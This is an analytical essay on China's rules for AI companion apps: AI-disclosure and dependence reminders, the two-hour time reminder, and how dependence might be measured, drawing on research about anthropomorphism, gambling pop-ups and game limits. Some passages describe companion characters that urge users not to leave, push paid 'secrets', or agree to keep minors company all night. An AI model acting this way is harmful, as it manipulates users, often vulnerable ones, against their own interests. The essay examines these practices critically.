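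Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging) or how people thought the task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group on days 7 and 14, but the difference was gone by day 21.

The researchers then asked people in the Replika group how far they thought the chatbot was conscious and could feel pain or love, remember, or act morally. These questions measured anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in something that is not human. People who had wanted company more on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more (correlation 0.40), but loneliness on the first day did not predict anthropomorphism. People who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported that it had a larger effect on their social life (correlation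 0.52). In a statistical model linking the three measures, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the connection between wanting company and reporting a social effect.

Guingrich and Graziano randomised who used Replika, but not how humanlike people thought it was, so this finding may not support premise 3. A supporter of disclosure could argue that if seeing a chatbot as humanlike gives it influence over people's lives, a reminder that reduces anthropomorphism should also reduce that influence. But people who found the conversations helpful could equally have come to see Replika as more human as a result. It is hard to tell which came first from correlations between questionnaires, even when the same people fill them in several times.

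A bigger difficulty is that people who anthropomorphised Replika more mostly said it had helped their social interactions and relationships. This link grew from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21. A reminder that made Replika seem less human might therefore take away something users value. They may be wrong about the benefit, since anthropomorphism had no significant relation to scores on the separate social health scale. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that regular users of companion chatbots described the relationships as good for their social health, while non-users thought such relationships would be harmful.

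The study also provides little evidence about strong attachment. Its participants were paid volunteers who had not sought out a companion, and ten minutes a day is light use. Four weeks after the experiment, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. China's dependence pop-up is meant for a small and unusual group of people, and their reactions could easily be lost in an average over ordinary volunteers.

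Guingrich and Graziano describe one study that did measure attachment directly. Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use a general chatbot in a social and emotional way for five weeks, and compared them with 60 who used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependency did not. People who saw the AI as more humanlike also reported somewhat more attachment, though this is again a correlation. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suspect that anthropomorphism helps chatbots reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, but say that direct evidence is limited. They cite one study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

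Premise 3 has some support, but anthropomorphism looks hard for a notice to change. In the Replika study it was associated with wanting company, which a pop-up does not reduce. The chatbot's behaviour between reminders can also strengthen attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which a more relationship-seeking AI raised every measure of attachment.

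### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo, of Michigan State University, have made the fullest case against premise 4. They published it in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the article is an opinion paper. It draws on other research and does not test reminders itself.

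Both researchers accept that emotional dependence can be harmful, though they doubt the remedy. Laestadius and her colleagues had earlier studied nearly 600 Reddit posts in which Replika users discussed mental health, and she told Scientific American that having one's feelings validated around the clock carries an "incredible risk of dependency".

They first argue that reminders may fail, because people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to an AI and form strong attachments anyway. The evidence for this is fairly good. Fraser and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own reading of the research, and the Data & Society interviews support it. But while the evidence shows that knowledge does not prevent attachment, attachment might still be weaker if reminders made users think of that knowledge more often.

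They also claim that reminders could deepen attachment. People confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them, and decades of research show that sharing intimate details makes people feel closer. A reminder that the partner is a machine might therefore encourage users to share more and become more attached. Each step has some support. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, participants expressed dependency after they told the chatbot about their problems and received support. But nobody seems to have measured whether a reminder makes people share more.

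The Freiburg experiment by Kleinert and colleagues gives a little evidence against the idea that people confide more when they think they are talking to an AI. Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers, averaging about 182 words against 198 in the other group. The share of words about themselves, their emotions and other people was practically the same in both groups, so if anything, the students told the AI slightly less. But they were strangers to their partner, and someone who has long confided in an AI companion might react differently.

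This claim is also hard to reconcile with the first one. If reminders tell users nothing new, it is hard to see why they would lead users to confide more. If reminders can change behaviour by bringing a known fact to mind, they could also weaken attachment, as supporters hope. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that reminders might lead some people to confide more and weaken attachment in others, and that nobody yet knows which is more common. That is a fair reply, but it is a stronger argument for running a trial than for rejecting reminders.

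The claim about distress is more convincing. The two researchers cite the "bittersweet paradox" of emotional connection with AI, a term from other work for when people get real support from a chatbot but feel sad that it is not a person. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt like having no one else. Laestadius warns that reminding an isolated person that the chatbot is not human may "backfire by making them feel even more alone".

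This participant was already sad without any pop-up, so the quotation does not show how much a reminder would add. A supporter might say that some sadness is useful if it prompts a person to ring a friend, and Liu's proposal to encourage contact with family seems to rely on this. That works better for users who have someone to ring. The official pop-up would remind other users of the problem without helping them solve it, unless the provider adds something more helpful than a statement that an AI wrote the replies.

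The most serious claim is that a reminder might contribute to a suicide. Campos-Castillo suggests that a user told that the companion cannot be reached in this reality may think of leaving this reality to join it. She says that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message. In her interview with Higley, she also mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots, both of whom had written a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. She adds that it is unclear whether that interest led to the chatbot use or whether earlier distress lay behind both. None of these cases shows that a reminder played a part, so they are weak evidence that reminders cause deaths, but they are a reason to test wording on vulnerable users before making it compulsory.

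Fraser and colleagues give the best short reply to the whole critique. They accept that users can know they are talking to an AI and still become intensely attached, but conclude that notices are worthwhile, though not sufficient, because they may reduce harmful anthropomorphism in some people with relatively little burden. The burden on providers is certainly low. Critics dispute whether it is also low for the loneliest users, and nobody has measured it.

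The practical disagreement is about timing. UW-Milwaukee reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo see some use for reminders but expect them to do more harm when someone has come to the chatbot out of loneliness than in lighter conversations. Laestadius wants research into when reminders should be paused. Oduro, by contrast, wants regular disclosures, including during emotionally heavy exchanges, even though the people in Data & Society's research already knew they were talking to software. Her disclosures would differ in content, covering the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence.

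China's dependence pop-up will often appear during an emotional conversation, which is the timing that worries Laestadius. It need not mention dependence or where to find help, and Oduro finds such content inadequate. Providers may add to the message, and a cautious one would add where else to find support.

### Deception, informed choice and attachment

The strength of the argument depends on what a reminder is for. Regulators tend to group several aims together, but a notice can prevent deception or help people choose without making anyone less attached.

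The case is strongest for preventing deception. It requires only that some users believe their partner is human and that a notice corrects them. In a companion experiment by the Freiburg researchers, all the students believed they were talking to a person. In personal conversations, they felt closer to partners whose answers an AI had written (4.48 on the nine-step scale) than to those whose answers came from humans (3.85). An AI passed off as human could therefore be a powerful tool for fraud. Premise 4 is also easier to defend here, since leaving someone deceived can be far worse than upsetting them with the truth. A permanent on-screen notice will be enough for most people. For someone as confused as Wongbandue, it would also matter that the character never claims to be real.

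If the goal is informed choice, a reminder succeeds if users understand what they are choosing, even if they keep choosing it. People care about the source of emotional support. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between openly labelled human and AI replies. Participants chose the human replies more often, but rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. Whether or not that preference is wise, people can act on it only if they know the source.

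But most companion users already know this, and repeating it does little to improve their choice. Facts about the product's limits and risks would do more, and the proposals by Cui Jingzi and Oduro both move toward providing them. There is a reasonable case for repeating these facts over time. Fraser and colleagues note that people often start using a chatbot for practical purposes and only later come to rely on it emotionally. There may therefore be no single moment when they decide to take up a companion, and a notice on the first day would come before they have made that choice.

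Reducing attachment is the hardest aim to defend because it needs all four premises. Premise 1 holds only in a weak sense, since the typical user knows the companion is an AI but can lose sight of that. The experiments behind premises 2 and 3 suggest a small effect, measured against the false belief that the companion is human, which few users hold. The risk in premise 4 is plausible but has not been measured. At most, one can reasonably expect reminders to weaken the bond slightly in some people while causing an unknown amount of distress in others.

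Liu's proposal fares better than this because it is narrower. It would remind users who have begun to confuse a virtual bond with a real one, which is a mistake that a reminder could correct. The final Measures instead trigger the reminder when a user becomes dependent, but a person can depend far too much on a companion while knowing that it is an AI.

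## The two-hour reminder

The two-hour reminder is based on the assumption that people absorbed in a conversation lose track of time. Unlike AI disclosure, it does not depend on users misunderstanding what they are talking to. A notice that two hours have passed gives users a moment to decide whether to continue, which is a more modest aim than changing how they feel about a character. Researchers have also tested time reminders more often than disclosure, though mostly on gamblers and phone users rather than people with AI companions.

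### From "pause" to "mind the time"

Article 18 of the final Measures keeps the two-hour interval of draft Article 17 and changes almost everything else.

| | Draft Article 17 | Final Article 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Continuous use passes two hours | Continuous use passes each further two hours |
| Means | A dynamic reminder, by pop-up or similar | Dialogue, a pop-up or similar |
| Message | Pause your use of the service | Mind how long you have used it |

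The word "each" (每) makes the final rule stricter for long sessions. Under the draft, a provider could have shown one pop-up after two hours and none after that. But the final rule requires a weaker message. "You have been chatting for two hours" would satisfy the final text but not the draft, which required a suggestion to stop. The reminder can also be less prominent. The Chinese text, as reproduced in Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), requires a "conspicuous" and "dynamic" reminder for excessive dependence but uses neither word for the time reminder.

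The addition of dialogue (对话) may be the most important change. It seems to let a companion app have the character give the reminder, so that an AI boyfriend remarks at ten o'clock that they have been talking since six and it is time for bed. Users might take this more seriously than a pop-up because they value the character's opinion. But they might also hear it as a sign that the character cares about them, in which case a rule against dependence could increase it. In a costume-drama role-play, users might not recognise a remark that night has fallen over the palace as a reminder. A provider that wanted to be safe would interrupt the story and state the time plainly.

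Some press accounts have made the rule sound broader than it is. Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* reported that people would have to be told they were using an AI at login and again every two hours. The draft required the login notice, but its two-hour prompt was only a suggestion to pause. Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) wrote that the final rules mandate "screen-time limits", but adults can dismiss every reminder and keep talking.

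The final Measures do not set a limit in hours, even for minors. Article 14 requires a minors' mode with optional settings that include time limits and regular "reality reminders". Several providers have set their own limits. Zhumengdao allows minors 40 minutes a day and tells them to rest every 15 minutes, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026), and Xingye, a companion app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, blocks minors from 22:00 to 06:00. A child in Zhumengdao's minors' mode will therefore never reach the two-hour reminder, which in practice applies to adults and to children who use adult accounts.

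Chinese commentators disagree somewhat about what the reminder is for. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), from the overseas edition of People's Daily, Zheng Qinghua of the Chinese Academy of Engineering presents it as part of an identity-reminder mechanism that prevents users from confusing AI with people. He also lists time reminders among the measures against addiction. The second description fits the final text better, since that text doesn't require the reminder to mention AI.

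### Counting continuous use

Neither the draft nor the final Measures defines continuous use, and much depends on the definition when a user takes breaks. Someone who chats without a break from 18:00 to 22:30 gets reminders at 20:00 and 22:00 under the final Measures, whereas the draft guaranteed only the one at 20:00.

Suppose instead that the person leaves for five minutes at 19:55, after 1 hour 55 minutes, to put the kettle on. A provider could treat the gap in three ways:

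- The clock runs through the break, and the reminder appears at 20:00, as the user returns.
- The clock stops during the break, and the reminder appears at 20:05.
- The clock goes back to zero, and the reminder appears at 22:00, if the user is still there.

All three seem compatible with the wording. The last would defeat the purpose of the rule, since nearly everyone gets up at least once in two hours. It would also suit a provider that prefers not to interrupt paying customers. An official could object that use with a five-minute break is still continuous in the ordinary sense, but that would be harder to argue if the user stopped for 20 minutes or for dinner.

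The reset rule matters even more for people who use a companion in short bursts. Ten separate 25-minute sessions add up to more than four hours in a day but may trigger no reminder, even though opening the app ten times a day is arguably a better sign of dependence than one long evening of use. Sessions are even harder to define in text chat. If a user sends one message every 15 minutes from breakfast to midnight, the provider could count that as sixteen hours of continuous use or as separate sessions of a minute or less, depending on how long a silence it allows before closing a session.

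Article 18 puts the duty on each provider separately. If someone spends 90 minutes in one app and then 90 minutes in another provider's app, neither provider has to issue a reminder, despite the three-hour total. The Measures don't require providers to pool usage times. Pooling would require them to share records of who talks to AI companions and when, which many users would mind more than missing a reminder. The rule covers use of the service, so a provider should add up a user's time across characters in the same app, and presumably across the user's phone and computer.

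Using several accounts with the same provider is an intermediate case. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), from the news app of a Guangzhou newspaper group, describes Zhou Qi, a student in the last year of junior secondary school who keeps different characters on four accounts. Three are adult accounts, verified with the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. She chats for two to three hours on school days and at least five on holidays. If she stays on one account, a school-day session may produce one reminder. If she divides that time among three of the accounts, the provider may record three people who each used the app for less than an hour.

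A user who falls asleep at 23:00 during a voice call has arguably stopped using the service, but the connection stays active. If the provider counts connection time, it will speak a reminder at 01:00 and may wake them. Counting only the user's speech avoids this but misses someone who lies awake for three hours listening to a character tell stories. A better rule might count listening and, after a long silence, have the service ask whether anyone is there and hang up if nobody answers.

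These gaps are small enough for a technical standard to close. A maximum pause and a daily total would deal with most of them.

### The method's origins in online games

Chinese regulators have required timed reminders before. In 2007 eight government bodies introduced an anti-addiction system for online games, often called the fatigue system. It applied to minors and to players who had not proved their age. The first three hours of play counted as healthy and earned full rewards. Between three and five hours, players earned half the usual experience points and items, and after five hours they earned nothing. The game showed prompts every hour in the first stage, every 30 minutes in the second, and every 15 minutes in the third.

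The 2007 system also had the reset rule that the 2026 text lacks. It added up playing time across breaks and returned the count to zero only after the player had been offline for a total of five hours. Someone who played for 25 minutes at the start of every hour would pass the three-hour mark five minutes into the eighth session and start to lose rewards. Under the 2026 text, an AI companion user with the same habit might never see a reminder.

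Later game rules replaced penalties with prohibitions. From November 2019, minors could play for up to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 22:00 and 08:00. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to play only from 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The two-hour reminder corresponds only to the prompt, the mildest element of the 2007 system.

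The largest independent test of whether the game limits worked is a 2023 paper by Zendle, Flick and colleagues, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. The paper used records from Unity, whose software runs inside a large share of the world's mobile games. The records covered more than 7 billion hours of play and over 2 billion accounts in China, in the months before and after the 2019 limits took effect. If the limits had reduced excessive play overall, the share of accounts with heavy play should have fallen.

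Heavy play did not fall after the change: an account was 1.14 times as likely to show it in a given week as before. Tiny differences are statistically detectable with so much data, so the researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or more as meaningful. They therefore interpreted the result as no practical change. An analysis of the 2021 limits had a similar result.

The study's main weakness is that the data did not include players' ages. The rules applied only to minors, who are a minority of players, so a real drop among them could disappear in the total. The data also tracked accounts rather than people, and the 2 billion accounts outnumbered China's 1.4 billion people. The records cover only games that use Unity's services. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time in its domestic games in September 2021, down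 from 6.4% a year earlier. But Tencent can count only the minors it recognises, so its figures treat a teenager playing on a grandparent's account as an adult.

The two findings are compatible. The limits probably cut play on accounts registered to children, while an unknown share of those children moved to accounts registered to adults, much as Zhou Qi did. This is discouraging for the companion rules, because the game limits blocked play and the two-hour reminder doesn't block anything. But adults also have no reason to borrow an identity card to avoid a pop-up they can dismiss in a second.

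Some in the industry, including the entertainment industry analyst Zhang Shule, want the stronger game rules extended to companion apps. Zhang argues in the Beijing Daily article that these apps have added game features, such as levels to climb and secrets to unlock, faster than regulators could respond, and that neither game licensing nor the anti-addiction system covers them.

The CAC does not appear to have published a reason for choosing two hours. The 2007 system put its first threshold at three hours, and New York and California chose three for their AI reminders. A closer precedent is the CAC's August 2023 proposal for the minors' mode on phones, which would have set default daily limits of 40 minutes for children under eight, one hour for those aged eight to 15, and two hours for those aged 16 and 17. The drafters may have taken the upper figure, or may have picked a round number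 that most ordinary users would not reach. No published research seems to identify two hours as the point at which talking to an AI becomes harmful.

### Do time prompts change what people do?

Gambling researchers have studied pop-ups the longest. Many gambling sites and machines interrupt players with a message about the time or money they have spent or their real chances of winning, and players can continue with one click. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021) combined 18 such studies in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*. On average, the messages improved gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation and players' beliefs about gambling by about 0.4. About 64% of the time, a randomly chosen player who saw the messages would gamble more moderately than a randomly chosen player who did not.

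That would be a strong result for a pop-up, but most of the experiments took place in laboratories, often with simulated games and over a short time. People behave more sensibly when a researcher is nearby and when they are not playing with their own money.

On a real gambling website the effect was much smaller. *Is “pop-up” messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) compared about 400,000 sessions before an operator introduced a pop-up with a similar number afterwards. The message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. About 1% of players who saw it stopped at that point, which made them nine times as likely to stop there as players before the change. In a follow-up on the same kind of site, Auer and Griffiths (2015) found that a plain message stopped 0.67% of the sessions that reached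 it, while one that added a comparison with other players and advice on common false beliefs stopped 1.39%.

This is probably the closest parallel to the Chinese rule, because it involves a real product, a fixed threshold, users already well into a session, and a message they can dismiss. If companion users responded like these gamblers, the reminder would end about ten of every 1,000 sessions that reached two hours. It could also have later effects that this figure excludes, such as a user finishing the scene and stopping twenty minutes later, or setting an alarm the next evening.

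Limits that people choose for themselves work better. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users for *Digital Addiction* (2022) and gave a randomly chosen group of them an app for setting daily limits on their own phone use. Setting a limit was optional and brought no reward. Over twelve weeks, people given the app spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, web browsers and video, a drop of about 16%. The participants had agreed to take part in a study of phone use, so they may have been readier than most to cut down. Still, the effect lasted for months, which most of the pop-up experiments have not shown.

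TikTok's prompt for teenagers, by contrast, uses a threshold chosen by the company rather than the user. Since 2023 the app has by default interrupted users under 18 after 60 minutes a day and asked for a passcode before they continue. In 2024 journalists at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read improperly redacted passages of a state lawsuit. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr reported in *TikTok executives know about app’s effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* that the company's tests found the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the same documents, one of TikTok's measures of success was whether the feature improved public trust in the company.

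These results suggest that a prompt works best when it enforces a decision the user has already made. Otherwise, most people dismiss it. The state chose the timing of the two-hour reminder for everyone, so it is closer to TikTok's prompt than to the self-set limits. A provider could easily improve on it by asking new users how long they would like to talk in an evening and reminding them of their answer. The final Measures require time-limit settings only in minors' mode, but providers are free to offer them to adults too.

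Conversation with a character differs from slot machines and video feeds in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. A slot machine pop-up can tell players how much they have lost, which bears directly on whether to keep playing. A companion user who reads that two hours have passed learns only the time, which is already on the screen. Closing a companion app, unlike closing a video feed, may also feel like walking out on someone mid-sentence. The character might then ask whether the user is really going so soon, in which case the product would be working against its own reminder. *AI陪伴，聊天时间越长就越好吗？研究发现没那么简单* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, gives this line as an example of how products prolong sessions. Article 19 forbids providers to obstruct a user who asks to leave, but a user who is only starting to think about leaving has not yet asked.

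A reminder from the companion itself could also work better than a pop-up. The draft rules permit reminders in dialogue, so the companion could draw on the conversation so far, wait for a natural break, and suggest continuing the story tomorrow. Providers may not use dialogue this way, since longer sessions bring in more money.

The reminder will also have to stand out among many other interruptions. After a Beijing Daily reporter exchanged just over ten messages with a new character on Xingye, the app said it had recorded "new secrets" and offered to reveal them for the equivalent of 4 yuan. A 羊城派 reporter exchanged 11 messages with a character in one app's minors' mode and saw three prompts to spend virtual currency. At that rate, a user will have dismissed dozens of sales prompts before the first time reminder appears, and will be used to dismissing them.

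### Is time a fair measure of dependence?

Article 18 puts the time reminder and the dependence reminder in the same paragraph, which suggests that the drafters saw long use as a warning sign of dependence. The best-known evidence for that view comes from a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025).

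The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and to one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or the user's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that the person could not control or that got in the way of daily life. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

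The assigned version and type of conversation made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. Whichever version they had, people who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and had more problematic use at the end of the trial. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more appealing as company were also more dependent on it.

The trial supports a two-hour rule less than it seems to. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. The average participant also used the chatbot for only a little over five minutes a day, and at that rate would need more than three weeks to accumulate the two hours that trigger a single reminder in China. We can infer little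 about the effects of one to three hours of use from a relationship observed between three and fifteen minutes.

Another objection is that the trial measured average daily use, while Article 18 bases its reminder on the length of an unbroken session. Someone who talks to a character for an hour every night never gets a reminder, despite spending 365 hours a year in conversation. Someone who spends five hours on an adventure story one Sunday a month gets two reminders each time, but the yearly total is only 60 hours. If the trial's finding holds at higher levels of use, the first person is the greater concern.

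Surveys of companion users suggest that the kind of use matters as well as the amount. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and examined chat histories that some of them donated. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the app for companionship. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being, particularly when people used the app intensively and disclosed a lot about themselves. The Huxiu commentary cites this study alongside a survey of 612 people in China, in which those emotionally attached to an AI were not necessarily worse off. Both surveys collected data at a single point in time, so neither establishes causation.

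The commentator, who writes under the name 倔牛聊陪伴AI and analyses companion products for the elderly, points out that usage figures show what a person did but not why. Someone who talks to an AI for three hours may be writing an exciting story with it, recovering from a bad day, or repeating an explanation because the AI keeps misunderstanding. The commentary imagines two old people. One chats for over an hour a day and is reluctant to stop. The other chats for about ten minutes, mentions a friend from long ago, and decides to ring them. The first looks like the more successful user on the company's dashboard. The commentator adds that the first may simply enjoy talking, and that a phone call doesn't prove anything about the second.

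Duration is a poor way to diagnose dependence. It will flag a novelist who spends hours writing with a chatbot and miss someone who checks in with a character forty times a day because they can no longer bear silence.

The two-hour reminder still has practical advantages. Because its threshold is a fixed number, a provider can measure the time without reading anyone's conversations, and an inspector can time a session to check whether the reminder appears. The dependence reminder has neither advantage. Zhang Linghan, who heads the institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that the hardest part of carrying out the new rules is that the point at which a provider must step in is vague, because there is no quantified standard for induced addiction or for emotional states that call for a human.

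A crude measure is also easier to accept when the consequences of an error are small. A wrongly flagged novelist loses two seconds closing a box. If the law locked people out after two hours, or reported them to their families, the same error rate would be intolerable. Anyone who wants a stronger remedy, as Zhang Shule does, will first need a better proxy. The missed cases are the more serious problem. A provider might come to treat the timer as its answer to dependence and look no further. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, warns against this in the People's Daily article. In Yao's view, pop-ups and a minors' mode are not enough to fulfil a platform's duty. It also matters whether the product's design draws users into longer conversations, and whether the provider acts effectively once it has found a risk.

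Yao also gives a reason to repeat reminders during use. As a conversation goes on, a child may gradually stop caring whether the other side is a machine and care more about getting a response. A duty to remind users every two hours at least applies while this is happening. However, this reasoning is about children, and many of them will be in a minors' mode that ends the session long before two hours.

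### How apps show their reminders

Companies outside China also use break reminders. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025, saying in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not measure success by time spent. During a long session, a box appears with the question "is this a good time for a break?", and the user can keep chatting. OpenAI did not say how long a session has to be, and it does not appear to have published figures on how many people stop. In December 2024, Character.AI announced a notice that would appear after an hour-long session, half the Chinese interval. A year later it went beyond reminders for users under 18 and ended their open-ended chat, after a transition in which it capped their chats at two hours a day.

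In China, reporters tested the minors' modes of ten companion apps for Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026), published on 14 July, a day before the duty began. They asked characters to chat all night and not remind them to sleep, and some characters agreed to keep them company until dawn. Apart from three apps with limits on minors' time (Zhumengdao, Talkmaker and 芋泥Neko), none displayed a reminder about the length of use. However, the article does not state how long each session lasted. Even a working app would show no two-hour reminder in a shorter session, so the result is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks.

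Two days later Beijing Daily found that Zhumengdao and ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang had both added a reminder after two hours of use. It did not describe the wording or say how long a break must be to restart the count. Its follow-up on 17 July complained that many apps' measures against addiction were a formality, but did not report a timed test. When 羊城派 tried eight apps in August, its reporters focused on age checks. Zhou Qi told them that adult mode "has no time limit", which the Measures allow, and did not mention seeing any reminder.

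Nobody seems to have published a test in which they used a Chinese companion app continuously for more than four hours and recorded what appeared. One tester could establish whether the second reminder arrives, whether it appears in a box or as a message from the character, and what happens after a five-minute break at 1 hour 55 minutes.

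## What counts as excessive dependence

The rules don't define excessive dependence (过度依赖), but they use two related terms, addictive tendency (沉迷倾向) and extreme emotion (极端情绪). Draft Article 16 placed addictive tendency next to excessive dependence, and China's rules on online games also use 沉迷 to mean addiction. Extreme emotion describes how someone feels at one moment, while dependence and addiction develop over weeks or months. For example, a man whose father died this morning may be in extreme distress the first time he opens the app, without depending on it.

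Article 8 of the final Measures hints at what the drafters had in mind. According to China Youth Daily's *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”* (2026), providers must not cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependence or addiction, harming users' real relationships. The last phrase could be a separate prohibition or the result that makes the other conduct unlawful. If it is the result, dependence goes too far when it damages a person's relationships with other people. But Article 8 concerns what providers may cause, and nothing in the Measures clearly applies its standard to the pop-up in Article 18. Article 18 also specifies "excessive" dependence, while Article 8 refers only to emotional dependence, so presumably a user may depend on a companion to some degree before the provider has to react.

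### Use, attachment, dependence and addiction

Heavy use means spending a lot of time with the companion or sending it a lot of messages. Emotional attachment means feeling a bond with it. Emotional dependence goes further, in that the person relies on the companion to manage their feelings and has trouble coping without it. Behavioural addiction means that the person has lost control of their use, suffers when it stops, and continues even though it is damaging their sleep, work, studies or relationships.

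These states often overlap, and one may lead to another, but they can also occur separately, as three invented examples show. A widow talks to a companion for an hour each evening and has started to see her friends more often. A student chats for 20 minutes a day but panics when the service is down. A novelist role-plays with AI characters for six hours a day to work out a book.

| | Widow | Student | Novelist |
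|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Moderate | No | Yes |
| Emotional attachment | Probably | Probably | Possibly, but the work does not require it |
| Emotional dependence | No clear sign | Probably | No sign |
| Behavioural addiction | No sign | One sign: distress without the service | No sign |

The widow would probably grieve if her companion disappeared, but people also grieve for dogs, and that isn't considered an illness. Her growing contact with friends is good evidence that the conversations are not replacing people. If she began to turn down invitations because they clashed with her hour with the companion, her use would look more like excessive dependence.

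The student is the hardest case to judge. Almost no one would worry about how much time she spends on the service, yet she seems to need it to stay calm. Her panic resembles withdrawal, but she may have had an anxiety disorder long before she installed the app, and 20 minutes of chat may be how she controls it. Whether her dependence is excessive depends largely on what else she can do when the service fails.

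The novelist's use would become a concern if she kept trying to stop in the evenings and could not, even if her total hours stayed the same.

### A scale for the bond

Psychologists at Beijing Normal University have built a questionnaire, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), to measure people's emotional bonds with AI (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*). They first interviewed 52 adults who had emotional relationships with AI, of whom 35 described a romance and 17 a friendship. They then wrote 51 statements based on the interviews, dropped two after expert review, and asked 673 Chinese adults with an average age of 23 to rate their agreement with the remaining 49 from 1 to 5.

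Of these adults, 199 saw AI as a tool or assistant. The other 474 saw it as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member, and the researchers built the scale from their answers alone. They split this group in half at random. In the first half they looked for sets of statements that people answered in similar ways, and discarded statements that fitted poorly. In the second half they checked that the same sets appeared again, which they did, with an acceptable fit. Twenty statements survived, five in each of four sets:

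- emotional realism, such as "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me"
- separation anxiety, such as expecting heartbreak if an update made the AI forget the user
- emotional investment, such as "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI"
- romantic intimacy, such as having exchanged declarations of love or proposals

The answers are consistent with one another (0.91 on an index where 1 is perfect). Average scores also rise in the expected order, from 2.23 among people who saw AI as a tool or assistant to 3.59 among those who saw it as a confidant and 4.17 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. This check is partly circular, since people who call an AI their boyfriend will naturally agree that the relationship feels real. Comparing scores with use is more informative. Among the 474, HAABI scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with daily time spent, so time accounts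 for about 7% of the differences in scores. The share of conversation that was emotional had a stronger correlation, 0.44, and accounts for about 19%.

HAABI therefore supports the distinction between heavy use and attachment, but it cannot identify excessive dependence, and Chen and colleagues do not offer it for that purpose. They leave open whether a strong bond is good or bad, and they set no score above which it becomes a problem. None of the twenty statements covers lost sleep, seeing less of friends or trying to cut down. The separation anxiety statements come closest to measuring dependence, but most of them are about how people expect to feel, which people may predict badly.

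A regulator who used the separation questions as a test would also flag most attached users. The average answer among the 474 was 4.02 out of 5, so the typical member of this group agreed that losing the AI would hurt. High scorers were more likely to report that talking to the AI gave their lives meaning and made them more optimistic (correlation 0.53). They may be overestimating the benefit, and a single survey cannot establish causation, but it would be odd to treat a high score as evidence of harm when high scorers tend to report benefits.

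The sample is also limited because it included no minors and nobody over 44, and schoolchildren and the elderly are the two groups that most worry Chinese officials. A romance novelist might also score high on romantic intimacy because of scenes she wrote for work.

### Signs of addiction on Reddit

Two studies look for harm more directly, in what people post on Reddit. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven communities about AI companions. In these posts, a language model found 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and a companion, which are the study's actual sample. The model sorted each exchange by the role the AI played, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and looked for signs of addiction.

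The signs come from a 2005 model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which has six components:

- salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and routine
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance: the person needs more and more of it
- withdrawal: the person feels bad when it stops
- conflict: it damages relationships, work or other goals
- relapse: the person tries to quit and fails

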